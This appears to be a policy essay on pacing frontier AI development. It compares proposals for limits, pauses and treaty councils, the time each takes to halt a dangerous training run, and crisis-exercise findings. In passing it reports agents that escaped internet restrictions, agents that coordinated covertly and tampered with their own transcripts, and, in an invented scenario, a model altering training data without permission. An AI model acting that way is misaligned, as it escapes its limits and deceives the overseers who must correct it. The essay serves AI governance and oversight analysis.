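OpenAI published its own proposal hours after Amodei's essay. *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Altman wants to limit how much smarter than people a superintelligence can become, with the limit rising as safety measures and human abilities improve. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, would also require companies to show stronger safeguards as their models pass successive thresholds. They didn't explain how anyone would enforce the proposal or mention a role for government, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026), a Chinese account of TechCrunch's reporting.

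OpenAI also disclosed that it had paused the training and evaluation of its most capable model in September after several security incidents, even though the pause hurt its competitive position. In one incident, an agent found a gap in OpenAI's restrictions on internet access and used public chatbot services, which exposed users' images.

OpenAI has been more specific about how to measure the thresholds. Pachocki wants to use pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. If a text has $N$ pieces and the model gave probability $p_i$ to the piece that actually came next at each point, then

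$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i, \qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{L}$$

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes how companies would adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measurements. They would promise not to cross each limit until they could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. Loss can also be expressed as perplexity, and lower is better for both. A model with a perplexity of 10 is as unsure, on average, as if it had to choose between ten equally likely continuations.

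A limit on loss has one big advantage over a limit on FLOP, which becomes looser as software improves. If a better method produces a better text predictor from the same computing, the loss will fall and show the improvement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a similar point from a METR employee who posts as Tenobrus. Engineers can also track the loss during training, so they could stop a run when it reached the limit.

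But loss doesn't measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches it to write code and solve scientific problems. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, considers this a drawback of using loss to set limits. A company could stay at the same loss for a year and still make its model a much better AI researcher. Pachocki concedes that loss is hard to compare between companies and misses much of the gain from step-by-step reasoning. 凤凰网 adds that OpenAI calculated its published figures on its own internal code, so outsiders can't check them. Kaplan published Anthropic's figures in return, so the two companies have at least begun to exchange the data a shared limit would require.

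The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* reports that Altman told employees about three pacing proposals the industry had discussed, and predicts that OpenAI will struggle to get every leading developer to agree on one. Amodei acknowledged in September that some agreements between competitors might also be illegal without government support.

### Whether American law is enough

Amodei's proposed law would bind companies in the United States. He still wants talks with China, but considers pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are enormous, and that safe development is possible. Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe development was impossible.

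This is a less favorable view of a pause than the company took in June, when it expected to join one if others verifiably did. The two statements are compatible if a pause is infeasible mainly because nobody can verify it yet. Calling a pause undesirable goes further than calling it infeasible, and would presumably make other governments less willing to build the verification systems Anthropic asked for.

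American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, according to a passage from Part 2 in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). A 60-day wait might cause a four-month delay, which would fit within that lead. The extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September would fit only if China also slowed down or fell further behind.

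Amodei's answer is partly to push China further behind. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports that Amodei supports three bills to tighten chip controls and thinks the United States has a large enough advantage to take reasonable precautions. Slowing the leader may also slow its followers somewhat, because they learn from its products and published methods. But tighter chip controls could make China less willing to negotiate, and Amodei also wants talks.

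Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, because researchers are more than a year or two from knowing how to make superintelligence safe. The American lead is much shorter than that, so an international deal is probably necessary. Lifland's disagreement with Amodei is therefore largely about how hard the safety problem is, since relying on American law makes sense for someone who expects to solve it in four months but not for someone who expects it to take ten years.

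The AI Futures Project would start with a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that the United States was serious. The two governments would then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown. One model for the deal is Plan A, from the group's scenario *AI 2040*, an international effort to pace frontier AI development within a broader set of policies. Another is MIRI's draft agreement, which Lifland calls Plan S and which would ban large training runs.

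The fallback, Plan B, applies only if the talks fail and the Chinese government seems determined to build superintelligence whatever happens. The United States would then resume development, but as slowly as it could without losing to China, and would try to slow China down by other means.

In the *AI 2040* scenario, international coordination comes before serious domestic regulation. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that starting with domestic regulation may be better in practice. According to its blog, the group thinks the US government could already require American companies to slow down with essentially no further preparation. Lifland would prefer to cap the computing a company may use for AI research, which would directly limit experiments and also limit how many AI researchers a company could run.

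If the United States paused first, it would give up some of its lead, so China might believe it was serious. But China would also have a reason to negotiate slowly, because each month of talks would use up another month of that lead. The two governments have been slow to set up even a channel for AI incidents, and a slowdown deal would be far more complicated. As the lead shrank, an American president would need to decide, probably with poor information, whether China was stalling or merely slow. A published end date that both sides could extend would make the plan safer, but it would also make the pause look less serious.

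Others want international work to start before the United States or China commits to a deal. *We must pressure AI companies* (Brakel, 2026) called on countries to press companies to immediately limit the use of AI to improve AI. It was written for the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on AI risk. Governments would meanwhile invest in hardware that could verify a later agreement between the two countries. This hardware would help with Anthropic's hardest condition, and governments could pay for it without giving up any of their lead.

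### A convention that lasts a month

In *Idea: The Intelligence Explosion Convention* (MacAskill, 2026), a rough note for the research organisation Forethought, the philosopher William MacAskill suggests combining a short pause with a conference. The United States would promise in advance to stop frontier AI development for one month once AI passed a certain threshold. A panel of experts would decide whether AI had passed it, guided by technical benchmarks and economic indicators.

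During that month the United States would host a convention to draft treaties for the intelligence explosion. Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused too and did not try to steal model weights. MacAskill expects that the United States would still have the final word, because it would be unlikely to agree to the plan otherwise.

MacAskill gives several reasons for waiting until the threshold. Leaders would find the danger easier to believe, better AI could help the delegates, and a fixed starting point would turn a gradual change into an event that politicians could respond to. Think tanks would also have a reason to prepare proposals. If the United States were well over a month ahead, it could pause and keep its lead.

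A month is very short for the agenda. MacAskill lists ten examples of what the treaties might cover, which leaves three days for each. They include limits on AI development, the spread of superintelligence, new weapons of mass destruction, resources in space and the oceans, the rights of digital beings, and protecting democracy once machines can replace soldiers and police.

In July 1944, delegates from 44 countries met at Bretton Woods and agreed on the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank in about three weeks, but American and British officials had already worked on the plans for about two years. The conference that wrote the UN Charter in 1945 took two months, starting from a text the great powers had drafted the year before. Governments took nine years to negotiate the law of the sea, which covers some of the same ocean resources as MacAskill's list.

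A month could therefore be enough to finish one or two nearly complete agreements, but not to write ten new ones. MacAskill partly anticipates this, noting that most of the work on a new constitution often happens before the convention meets. He thinks the strongest alternative to a convention is to start regulating these issues now. The two approaches overlap, since a convention could hardly succeed without years of preparation.

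AI could draft treaty language in minutes and predict how each government would react to it, which might shorten some of the work. But it could not give delegates permission to agree, and Russia's chief delegate reportedly lacked that permission at the autonomous-weapons talks. Delegates would also have to trust help from AI systems whose future they were deciding, most of them probably built by American companies.

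The pause also ends after a month unless the United States extends it, so a government or company that dislikes the draft treaties only has to wait for development to resume. Even treaties signed on the last day would not yet be in force. MacAskill suggests that the convention could continue if it needed longer. It would be more useful to decide beforehand that the pause will last until the delegates have adopted interim limits on AI, and to leave space and the oceans for later. But it would be much harder to get the United States to promise a pause with no end date.

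A country that pauses for a month also gives up more progress when research is fast. If China refused to join and its companies were working at ten times today's pace, they would make as much progress during the convention as they now make in ten months. That would wipe out most or all of the current American lead. MacAskill's plan would keep Chinese delegates out of the convention, but it would not stop Chinese companies. The United States could protect its lead by agreeing to pause only if China verifiably paused too, but inspectors would then need a way to check China's pause before the convention began.

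### Objections to pacing

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, has warned for years against central control of advanced AI. In a July 2024 letter, he argued that open-source models, which anyone can download and modify, would keep power from concentrating in a few companies. A year later, he criticised others in the industry for wanting to direct superintelligence centrally. The concern is widespread. Days before the July 2026 statement, nearly every major technology company signed a letter urging the Trump administration to protect open-source AI, according to The AI Daily Brief.

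Pacing creates a new kind of power, because an agency that can lengthen a waiting period could do so to punish a company the government dislikes. The June order against Anthropic showed how quickly officials can act on evidence that a company disputes. A right to appeal and clear rules about what justifies an extension would help.

Leaving the research alone could concentrate power even more, though. If a software feedback loop ran inside one company, its managers might control far more capable AI than competitors or the public had. A waiting period would give others more time to catch up, and Patel's version would give the public access to each model before its developer used it much to build the next. Zhao, who signed the July statement, works for Zuckerberg, so this is not simply a dispute between Meta and its rivals.

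Some critics suspect that the leading companies want to lock in their lead. Nolan (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* that Anthropic published its June text while preparing to go public at a valuation of almost $1 trillion. Warning that a product may soon become extraordinarily powerful is also a way to sell it. Ethan Mollick of the Wharton business school saw some marketing in the text, along with "a lot of very sincere beliefs", according to *RSI Is the New AGI*.

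Amodei argues that Anthropic can move the industry towards safer practices, and can do so better when it is ahead, but he admits that being ahead also speeds everyone up. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic is therefore racing to superintelligence to promote safety standards that are still badly inadequate.

Whether pacing protects the leaders depends on how the rules define a new model. Under a common limit on capability, the leader has to stop while its rivals catch up, so its lead shrinks. The same happens if a waiting period covers only models better than any before them. If each company has to wait after improving on its own last model, everyone slows down and the order stays much the same. Rich companies can more easily afford testing and evaluators, so regulators could exempt developers well behind the frontier, or pay for the evaluations from a levy on the largest companies.

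The companies' motives also matter less if a law applies to everyone. A company that wanted only to block competitors would probably prefer weak federal rules that replaced stricter state laws. Lotz quotes Amodei as wanting a federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas. Amodei also opposes using the law to shield AI companies from lawsuits, and Brakel insists that governments must not do so.

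A more serious objection is that if AI is going to cure many diseases, slowing it down will mean that people die who could have been saved. The objection is personal for Amodei, whose father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later.

As a rough estimate, if advanced AI would eventually prevent a tenth of the approximately 62 million deaths each year, a 126-day delay would result in about 2 million more deaths. That is about one in 4,000 of the people alive today, so the delay would prevent more deaths than it caused if it reduced the chance of AI killing everyone by more than 0.03 percentage points. A ten-year delay would result in 62 million more deaths and would have to reduce the chance by about 0.75 points.

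People who fear extinction will readily accept both figures, while those who consider it a fantasy will count only the deaths. The calculation also leaves out smaller disasters, which favour delay, and poverty and illness that do not kill, which count against it.

The waiting period avoids part of this harm because hospitals and laboratories could use a new model from the first day, while the company's own AI researchers waited. Later models would still reach patients a few months late. Under the AI Futures Project's plans, patients could wait many years for those models, and Lifland would accept that delay to avoid building a superintelligence that nobody can control.

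## The same emergency under each arrangement

The arrangements are easier to compare if each has to deal with the same emergency. The one used here is invented.

An American company is training a successor model, and its existing models do most of the research. Every two weeks, outside evaluators who work in the company's offices test a saved copy of the new model. In the latest round, the copy completes research tasks that the company had not expected its models to manage for another year. The logs also contain signs that one of the older models changed some of the training data without permission. The company suspects that the test was faulty and that an ordinary bug changed the data, and it may be right. No copy of the new model has left the data centre, and training continues.

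### Five stages

Before the run stops, somebody has to detect a sign of danger, notify the body in charge, confirm that the sign is real, decide what to do, and carry out the decision. Nobody has timed the whole sequence. Under the assumptions in the table, the steps other than the decision take a total of 22 days, the same as in the earlier example of a 52-day delay.

| Stage | Time assumed | Basis |
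|---|---|---|
| Detect | 14 days | Longest wait if evaluators test every two weeks |
| Notify | 2 days | A guess, since companies have no duty to tell an international body |
| Confirm | 5 days | Time a government has to answer a complaint in MIRI's draft |
| Decide | 12 hours to 5 months | Depends on the arrangement |
| Carry out | 1 day | The June order against Anthropic took effect the same evening |

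No one has established how quickly evaluators would recognise a dangerous model during training. They would depend partly on logs, which a model may try to alter. Chan and colleagues report that about 1,200 OpenAI agents took part in the Hugging Face break-in. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but they coordinated over a makeshift message board and tried to tamper with their own transcripts.

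A secret run would be harder to detect. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) relies on a single analysis to show that outsiders can find a data centre with the computing power of 10,000 H100s, and it does not settle how small a site they could still find.

Five days for confirmation is probably optimistic. Other governments would want proof that the evaluators had tested the right model, and the company would want to protect its secrets. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes secure hardware that runs only code both sides have approved, but existing chips may not withstand tampering by a determined government. Even a secure test might not show whether the model is dangerous, because the science of evaluating models is immature. If confirmation took eleven weeks, the time METR needed to measure Anthropic's progress, the stages other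 than the decision would take 94 days instead of 22.

Carrying out the halt could be quick if the company cooperates. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) rated how ready various measures were. Controls at the data centre, including kill switches for chips, received the top rating, which means no technical obstacle remains. Controls built into the chips themselves received the lowest, because they lack even working prototypes. These ratings don't measure how long a shutdown takes, and the June order is only a rough guide to that because it didn't stop any training.

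Stopping the run also doesn't remove the danger. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) distinguishes containing an AI system from neutralising the threat, and warns that lifting containment too early brings back the original problem. In the invented emergency, the company would have to find out what the older model did to the training data before it could safely resume the run.

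### What the decision time costs

The table shows how much progress AI would make during the decision alone, measured at today's pace. The decision times roughly match precedents described earlier, from the 12-hour vote on a chemical weapons inspection to the nearly five months WHO took to declare the 2014 Ebola emergency.

| Time to decide | Speed multiple of 1 | Speed multiple of 3 | Speed multiple of 10 |
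|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 12 hours | 1.5 days | 5 days |
| 96 hours | 4 days | 12 days | 40 days |
| 7 days | 7 days | 3 weeks | 10 weeks |
| 30 days | 30 days | 3 months | 10 months |
| 5 months | 5 months | 15 months | 4 years and 2 months |

If AI research runs at ten times today's pace, it makes what would now be 10 months of progress during the 30 days a council takes to decide, and about 7 more months during the other four stages.

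The next table shows how the invented emergency would play out under each arrangement. Research is assumed to move at ten times today's pace, except in the last row, where a pacing agreement holds it to twice today's pace. The decision times are illustrative.

| Arrangement | Time to decide | Total delay | Progress before the halt | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A treaty council votes on a halt | 30 days | 52 days | 17 months | A veto or a split vote lets the run continue |
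| The host government acts alone | 7 days | 29 days | 9.5 months | It would rather stay ahead of its rivals |
| An expert committee decides | 96 hours | 26 days | 8.5 months | The experts disagree about ambiguous evidence |
| An official uses an emergency power | 12 hours | 22.5 days | 7.5 months | The host government ignores the order |
| A weekly licence runs out | Up to 7 days | 16 to 23 days | 5 to 7.5 months | Renewals have become automatic |
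| A treaty council votes, with pacing | 30 days | 52 days | 3.5 months | A company secretly exceeds the limit |

The default-off rule is of limited help here because the council has already approved this run. Unless that approval expires, the council needs enough votes to halt the run, like any other treaty council. If the chips needed weekly licences, inspectors could refuse the next renewal while they investigated, so the halt wouldn't have to wait for confirmation.

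Pacing does best in the table even though its decision is the slowest, because a lower speed multiple means less research gets done during every stage, including the two weeks before anyone notices anything. But pacing has to be in force before the emergency. A government that first proposed it on the day of the alarm would gain nothing for this run.

### When a faster decision stops helping

Once an official can decide in 12 hours, an instant decision would save only another half day. Testing the model every day instead of every two weeks would save 13 days, so at that point money would be better spent on evaluators than on faster voting.

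Suppose governments are willing to let AI make at most 90 days' progress, at today's pace, before a halt takes effect. With a speed multiple of $M$ and 22 days for the other stages, the number of days left for the decision is

$$T = \frac{90}{M} - 22$$

At today's pace the council has 68 days to decide, which is enough for an ordinary diplomatic process. At three times the pace it has 8 days, so it needs a committee or an official. At ten times the pace it has minus 13 days, meaning that the limit passes before anyone is asked to decide. Beyond about four times today's pace, no decision rule can meet the target unless the other stages also become faster.

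Gruetzemacher notes that some incidents could unfold faster than people can make decisions, and recommends that engineers install automatic circuit breakers in advance to handle accidents, such as many AI systems interacting in ways nobody planned. An AI system that is deliberately working against people can adapt to a fixed response, so officials need increasingly strong measures that they can authorise one at a time. The invented emergency could be either kind. An automatic pause would be a sensible first step because it is easy to reverse, but somebody would still have to work out whether the older model had acted deliberately.

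### What crisis exercises have found

Nobody has faced this emergency, but officials have rehearsed similar ones. RAND, an American research organisation, runs Infinite Potential, a series of exercises on advanced AI. Girven, who works on the series, counts 52 runs of nine scenarios within about a year, with more than 1,400 player hours. In each two-hour exercise, usually 10 to 16 people play senior American officials who have to advise the president on a crisis that changes halfway through.

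*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of the game scenario closest to a loss of control. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts. The scenario begins with a cyberattack on robots, vehicles and infrastructure that kills 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later in the game, the players learn that AI agents carried out the attack and are spreading around the world.

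The players' advice depended heavily on who they thought was responsible. They wanted to prepare for a conflict over Taiwan if China had attacked, but to work with China to lock down networks if an AI system had gone rogue. They didn't think the government could do both at once, and they looked for steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised. They also wanted a plan for shutting down infected systems, which they believed the United States lacked, and a private channel to Beijing. All four groups thought they would need international cooperation but would struggle to arrange it in time.

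In another scenario, China announces a $200 billion programme to build human-level AI within a year, and then an American company claims to have built it already. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, found over six runs that players' advice depended on how much time they thought they had. Those who expected whoever got there first to gain a lasting advantage favoured more aggressive action, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. Others, more worried about safety, were willing to give up some of the American lead in exchange for an understanding with China. All the players had the same scenario, so they might still have disagreed even with better information about the other country's programme.

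In the biological scenario, an AI-designed virus escapes by accident. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises with 119 participants, who ranked early warning and disease surveillance as the most urgent need.

A separate RAND project tested how governments respond when they have a stake in the company at fault. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes one session each in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played the cabinet of a country that had funded an AI model criminals were now using for cyberattacks. The officials spent time debating whether the attacks were a national crisis, and concluded that they needed thresholds agreed in advance. They had to rely on the developer's own account of the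 risk, and found international negotiations too slow to help.

Intelligence Rising, a game that a small group of researchers has developed since 2018, includes the rivalry between countries. Four teams usually play two governments and two technology companies, and can keep some of their moves secret. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games played between 2020 and 2024. Teams that left negotiations until the end usually failed to find terms both governments accepted. In the few games that produced an agreement to slow down or to develop AI jointly, the facilitator asked each team privately whether it would comply, and usually at least one cheated.

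The AI Futures Project's exercise, based on its *AI 2027* scenario, makes time pressure part of the rules. Adler's *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* describes about a dozen people playing figures such as the president, in 30-minute rounds that each represent a few months. AI improves at the scenario's pace, whether or not the players agree with that forecast. Adler played the AI, and a dice roll determined that it would put its own survival above human interests.

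These exercises are better at showing what officials lack than at predicting what they would do. The organisers decided how fast events moved, so nobody can use the games to estimate how long a real council would take. RAND's players only advised a president and didn't have to win a vote among governments. The facilitators of Intelligence Rising also designed it and wrote the study, and they had filled in reports on only 17 of the 43 games. They built the game so that companies race ahead unless governments act early, so it is unsurprising that governments fell behind. Many players already worked on AI risk or were training to do so.

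Still, officials in both RAND's American and European exercises struggled to work out what was happening and how serious it was. This is part of the confirmation stage, which designers of voting rules could overlook. The officials wanted evidence and plans they could have prepared beforehand.

### What would settle the disagreements

The speed multiple matters most, because it determines whether the slower arrangements are good enough. At METR's estimate of about two for Anthropic, a council would have 23 days to decide under the 90-day target. Preferring a council is reasonable for someone who expects the multiple to stay there, but not for someone who expects ten. Chan and colleagues want companies to report how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI researchers, and how much of the research AI contributes. These figures would help show whether a shortage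 of computing power will hold back the software feedback loop. Governments could require companies to report them now, without first agreeing on whether it will.

It is also unclear whether a host government would obey a halt that went against its interests. The June order shows that Washington will stop an American company when it considers this necessary, but Washington made that decision itself. The officials in the European exercises saw how damaging it would be to act against a company their own government had backed.

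*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models when two rival countries would keep to a pause. In the main example, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that stops, because the follower had been learning much of what it knew from the leader. The leader would therefore lose less at first by obeying a halt than the size of its lead suggests.

This protection shrinks as both countries install more chips. After two years, a country that broke the pause could catch up in under six months, which leaves the other less time to respond. Deterring cheating therefore takes more monitoring, and eventually the monitoring costs more than the pause is worth to one of them. In Gan's example, this happens after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to almost 32 months, while doubling it prevents any agreement. Because the scenario is illustrative, the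 general pattern is more reliable than the exact durations. Governments therefore seem more likely to obey a short halt than an open-ended one.

A drill would be better evidence than a model. The United States and China could each stop a minor training run at the other's request and let inspectors check. Because stopping a minor run is a small sacrifice, a refusal would reveal a lot and compliance would reveal less. Compliance would still show both governments how long the last stage takes.

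Governments could use much the same method to test whether warnings arrive in time. An auditor could plant a harmless warning sign in a company's logs without telling the evaluators, then count the days until they report it. Companies could also publish the time between the first trace of each of this year's incidents in the logs and when a person noticed it.

Average detection rates would mislead if somebody were trying to hide a run. As *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) explains, a cheat will choose the route where detection is least likely. If inspectors would catch a smuggled chip 90% of the time but a hidden data centre only 30% of the time, the system's real detection rate is close to 30%.

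Checking more often catches problems sooner but also produces more false alarms. Suppose six companies are each training a successor, and 1% of the tests wrongly indicate danger.

| How often evaluators test | Longest wait before a test | False alarms per year | Company-days lost to 14-day halts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every two weeks | 14 days | 1.6 | 22 |
| Every week | 7 days | 3 | 44 |
| Every day | 1 day | 22 | 307 |

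Daily testing would stop each company for about 51 days a year on average, and companies would soon demand an end to the system. If a second test on a different part of the model's behavior cleared nine out of ten false alarms within a day, daily testing would lead to about two unnecessary halts a year. The 1% is a guess, because no country has operated such alarms. Evaluators could find the real rate by running the alarms silently for a year and recording every halt they would have caused.

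Ambiguous findings will remain even if the tests improve. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists them among the main challenges for verification but suggests they may be manageable. A two-week pause would give the members time to resolve some of them.

The most hopeful answer to fast AI research is that AI could speed up governments too. Chan and colleagues recommend developing safe ways to use AI in policymaking, along with emergency plans for extreme AI progress. But if AI tools made the council's briefings almost instant, the total delay in the earlier example would only fall from 52 days to 42.

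That is a modest gain if research accelerates at the same time. If the speed multiple rises from 3 to 10, the total delay has to fall by 70%, from 52 days to less than 16, just to keep progress before a halt from increasing. AI would have to shorten detection, confirmation and bargaining as well as briefings.

Scher and Thiergart suggest that an AI system trusted by both governments could help with confirmation by examining a company's model and reporting only its conclusion, so the company would not have to reveal its methods to a rival. But somebody would have to build such a system. Barnett and colleagues gave automated auditors their lowest readiness rating, and Chan and colleagues consider reliable oversight by AI an unsolved problem. In the invented emergency, using the company's own models would be the quickest way to investigate, but one of those models is itself under suspicion.

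RAND could test the benefit of AI assistants by giving them to some groups of officials and only human staff to others, then comparing the groups' speed and mistakes. If the assisted groups were faster but more easily misled, AI might be safer for preparing plans than for advising during the crisis.

### Remedies that work together

Governments can combine many of these remedies because they affect different stages. A default-off rule could cover large runs, which would need licences that expire every week. Smaller runs could begin without approval, but an official could halt any of them for 14 days after a listed event, such as a model disabling its monitoring. This authority to halt would cover small runs that better software had made unexpectedly powerful.

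The expert committee could then confirm the danger during the halt instead of before it. The members would need the committee's findings when they voted on extending the halt. The treaty council would still handle the work that can take months, including setting the limits, the list of events and the budget for evaluators.

With this combination, the invented emergency might go as follows. Daily testing reveals the sign within a day, the evaluators report it within six hours, and a second test takes another day. The official decides in 12 hours, and the company stops the run a day later. The total is 3.75 days, compared with 52 for the council alone. In that time, AI research at ten times today's pace would make as much progress as it now makes in about five weeks. If a pacing agreement held research to twice today's pace, it would make about one week's worth of progress.

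Other combinations can make matters worse. In Gan's model, a leading country that limits its own companies while its rival keeps racing can lower the risk from its own AI but raise the risk to the world. A required delay before companies use new models for research has this effect, because it slows the leader most at the end of the race, when the follower can catch up with a very capable model of its own. The finding depends on Gan's assumptions about the two countries, but it is still a reason to pair a national waiting period with an agreement that binds the rival or with measures that slow the rival's research. Those measures could make an agreement harder to reach.

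Starting with inspections would support most of the combinations. Scher and Thiergart think physical inspections could begin immediately if governments allowed them, whereas most other verification methods need years of research. Inspectors who already know the building could help confirm an alarm and check that the chips have stopped. Inspections would also give the two governments practice in admitting each other's officials before an emergency.
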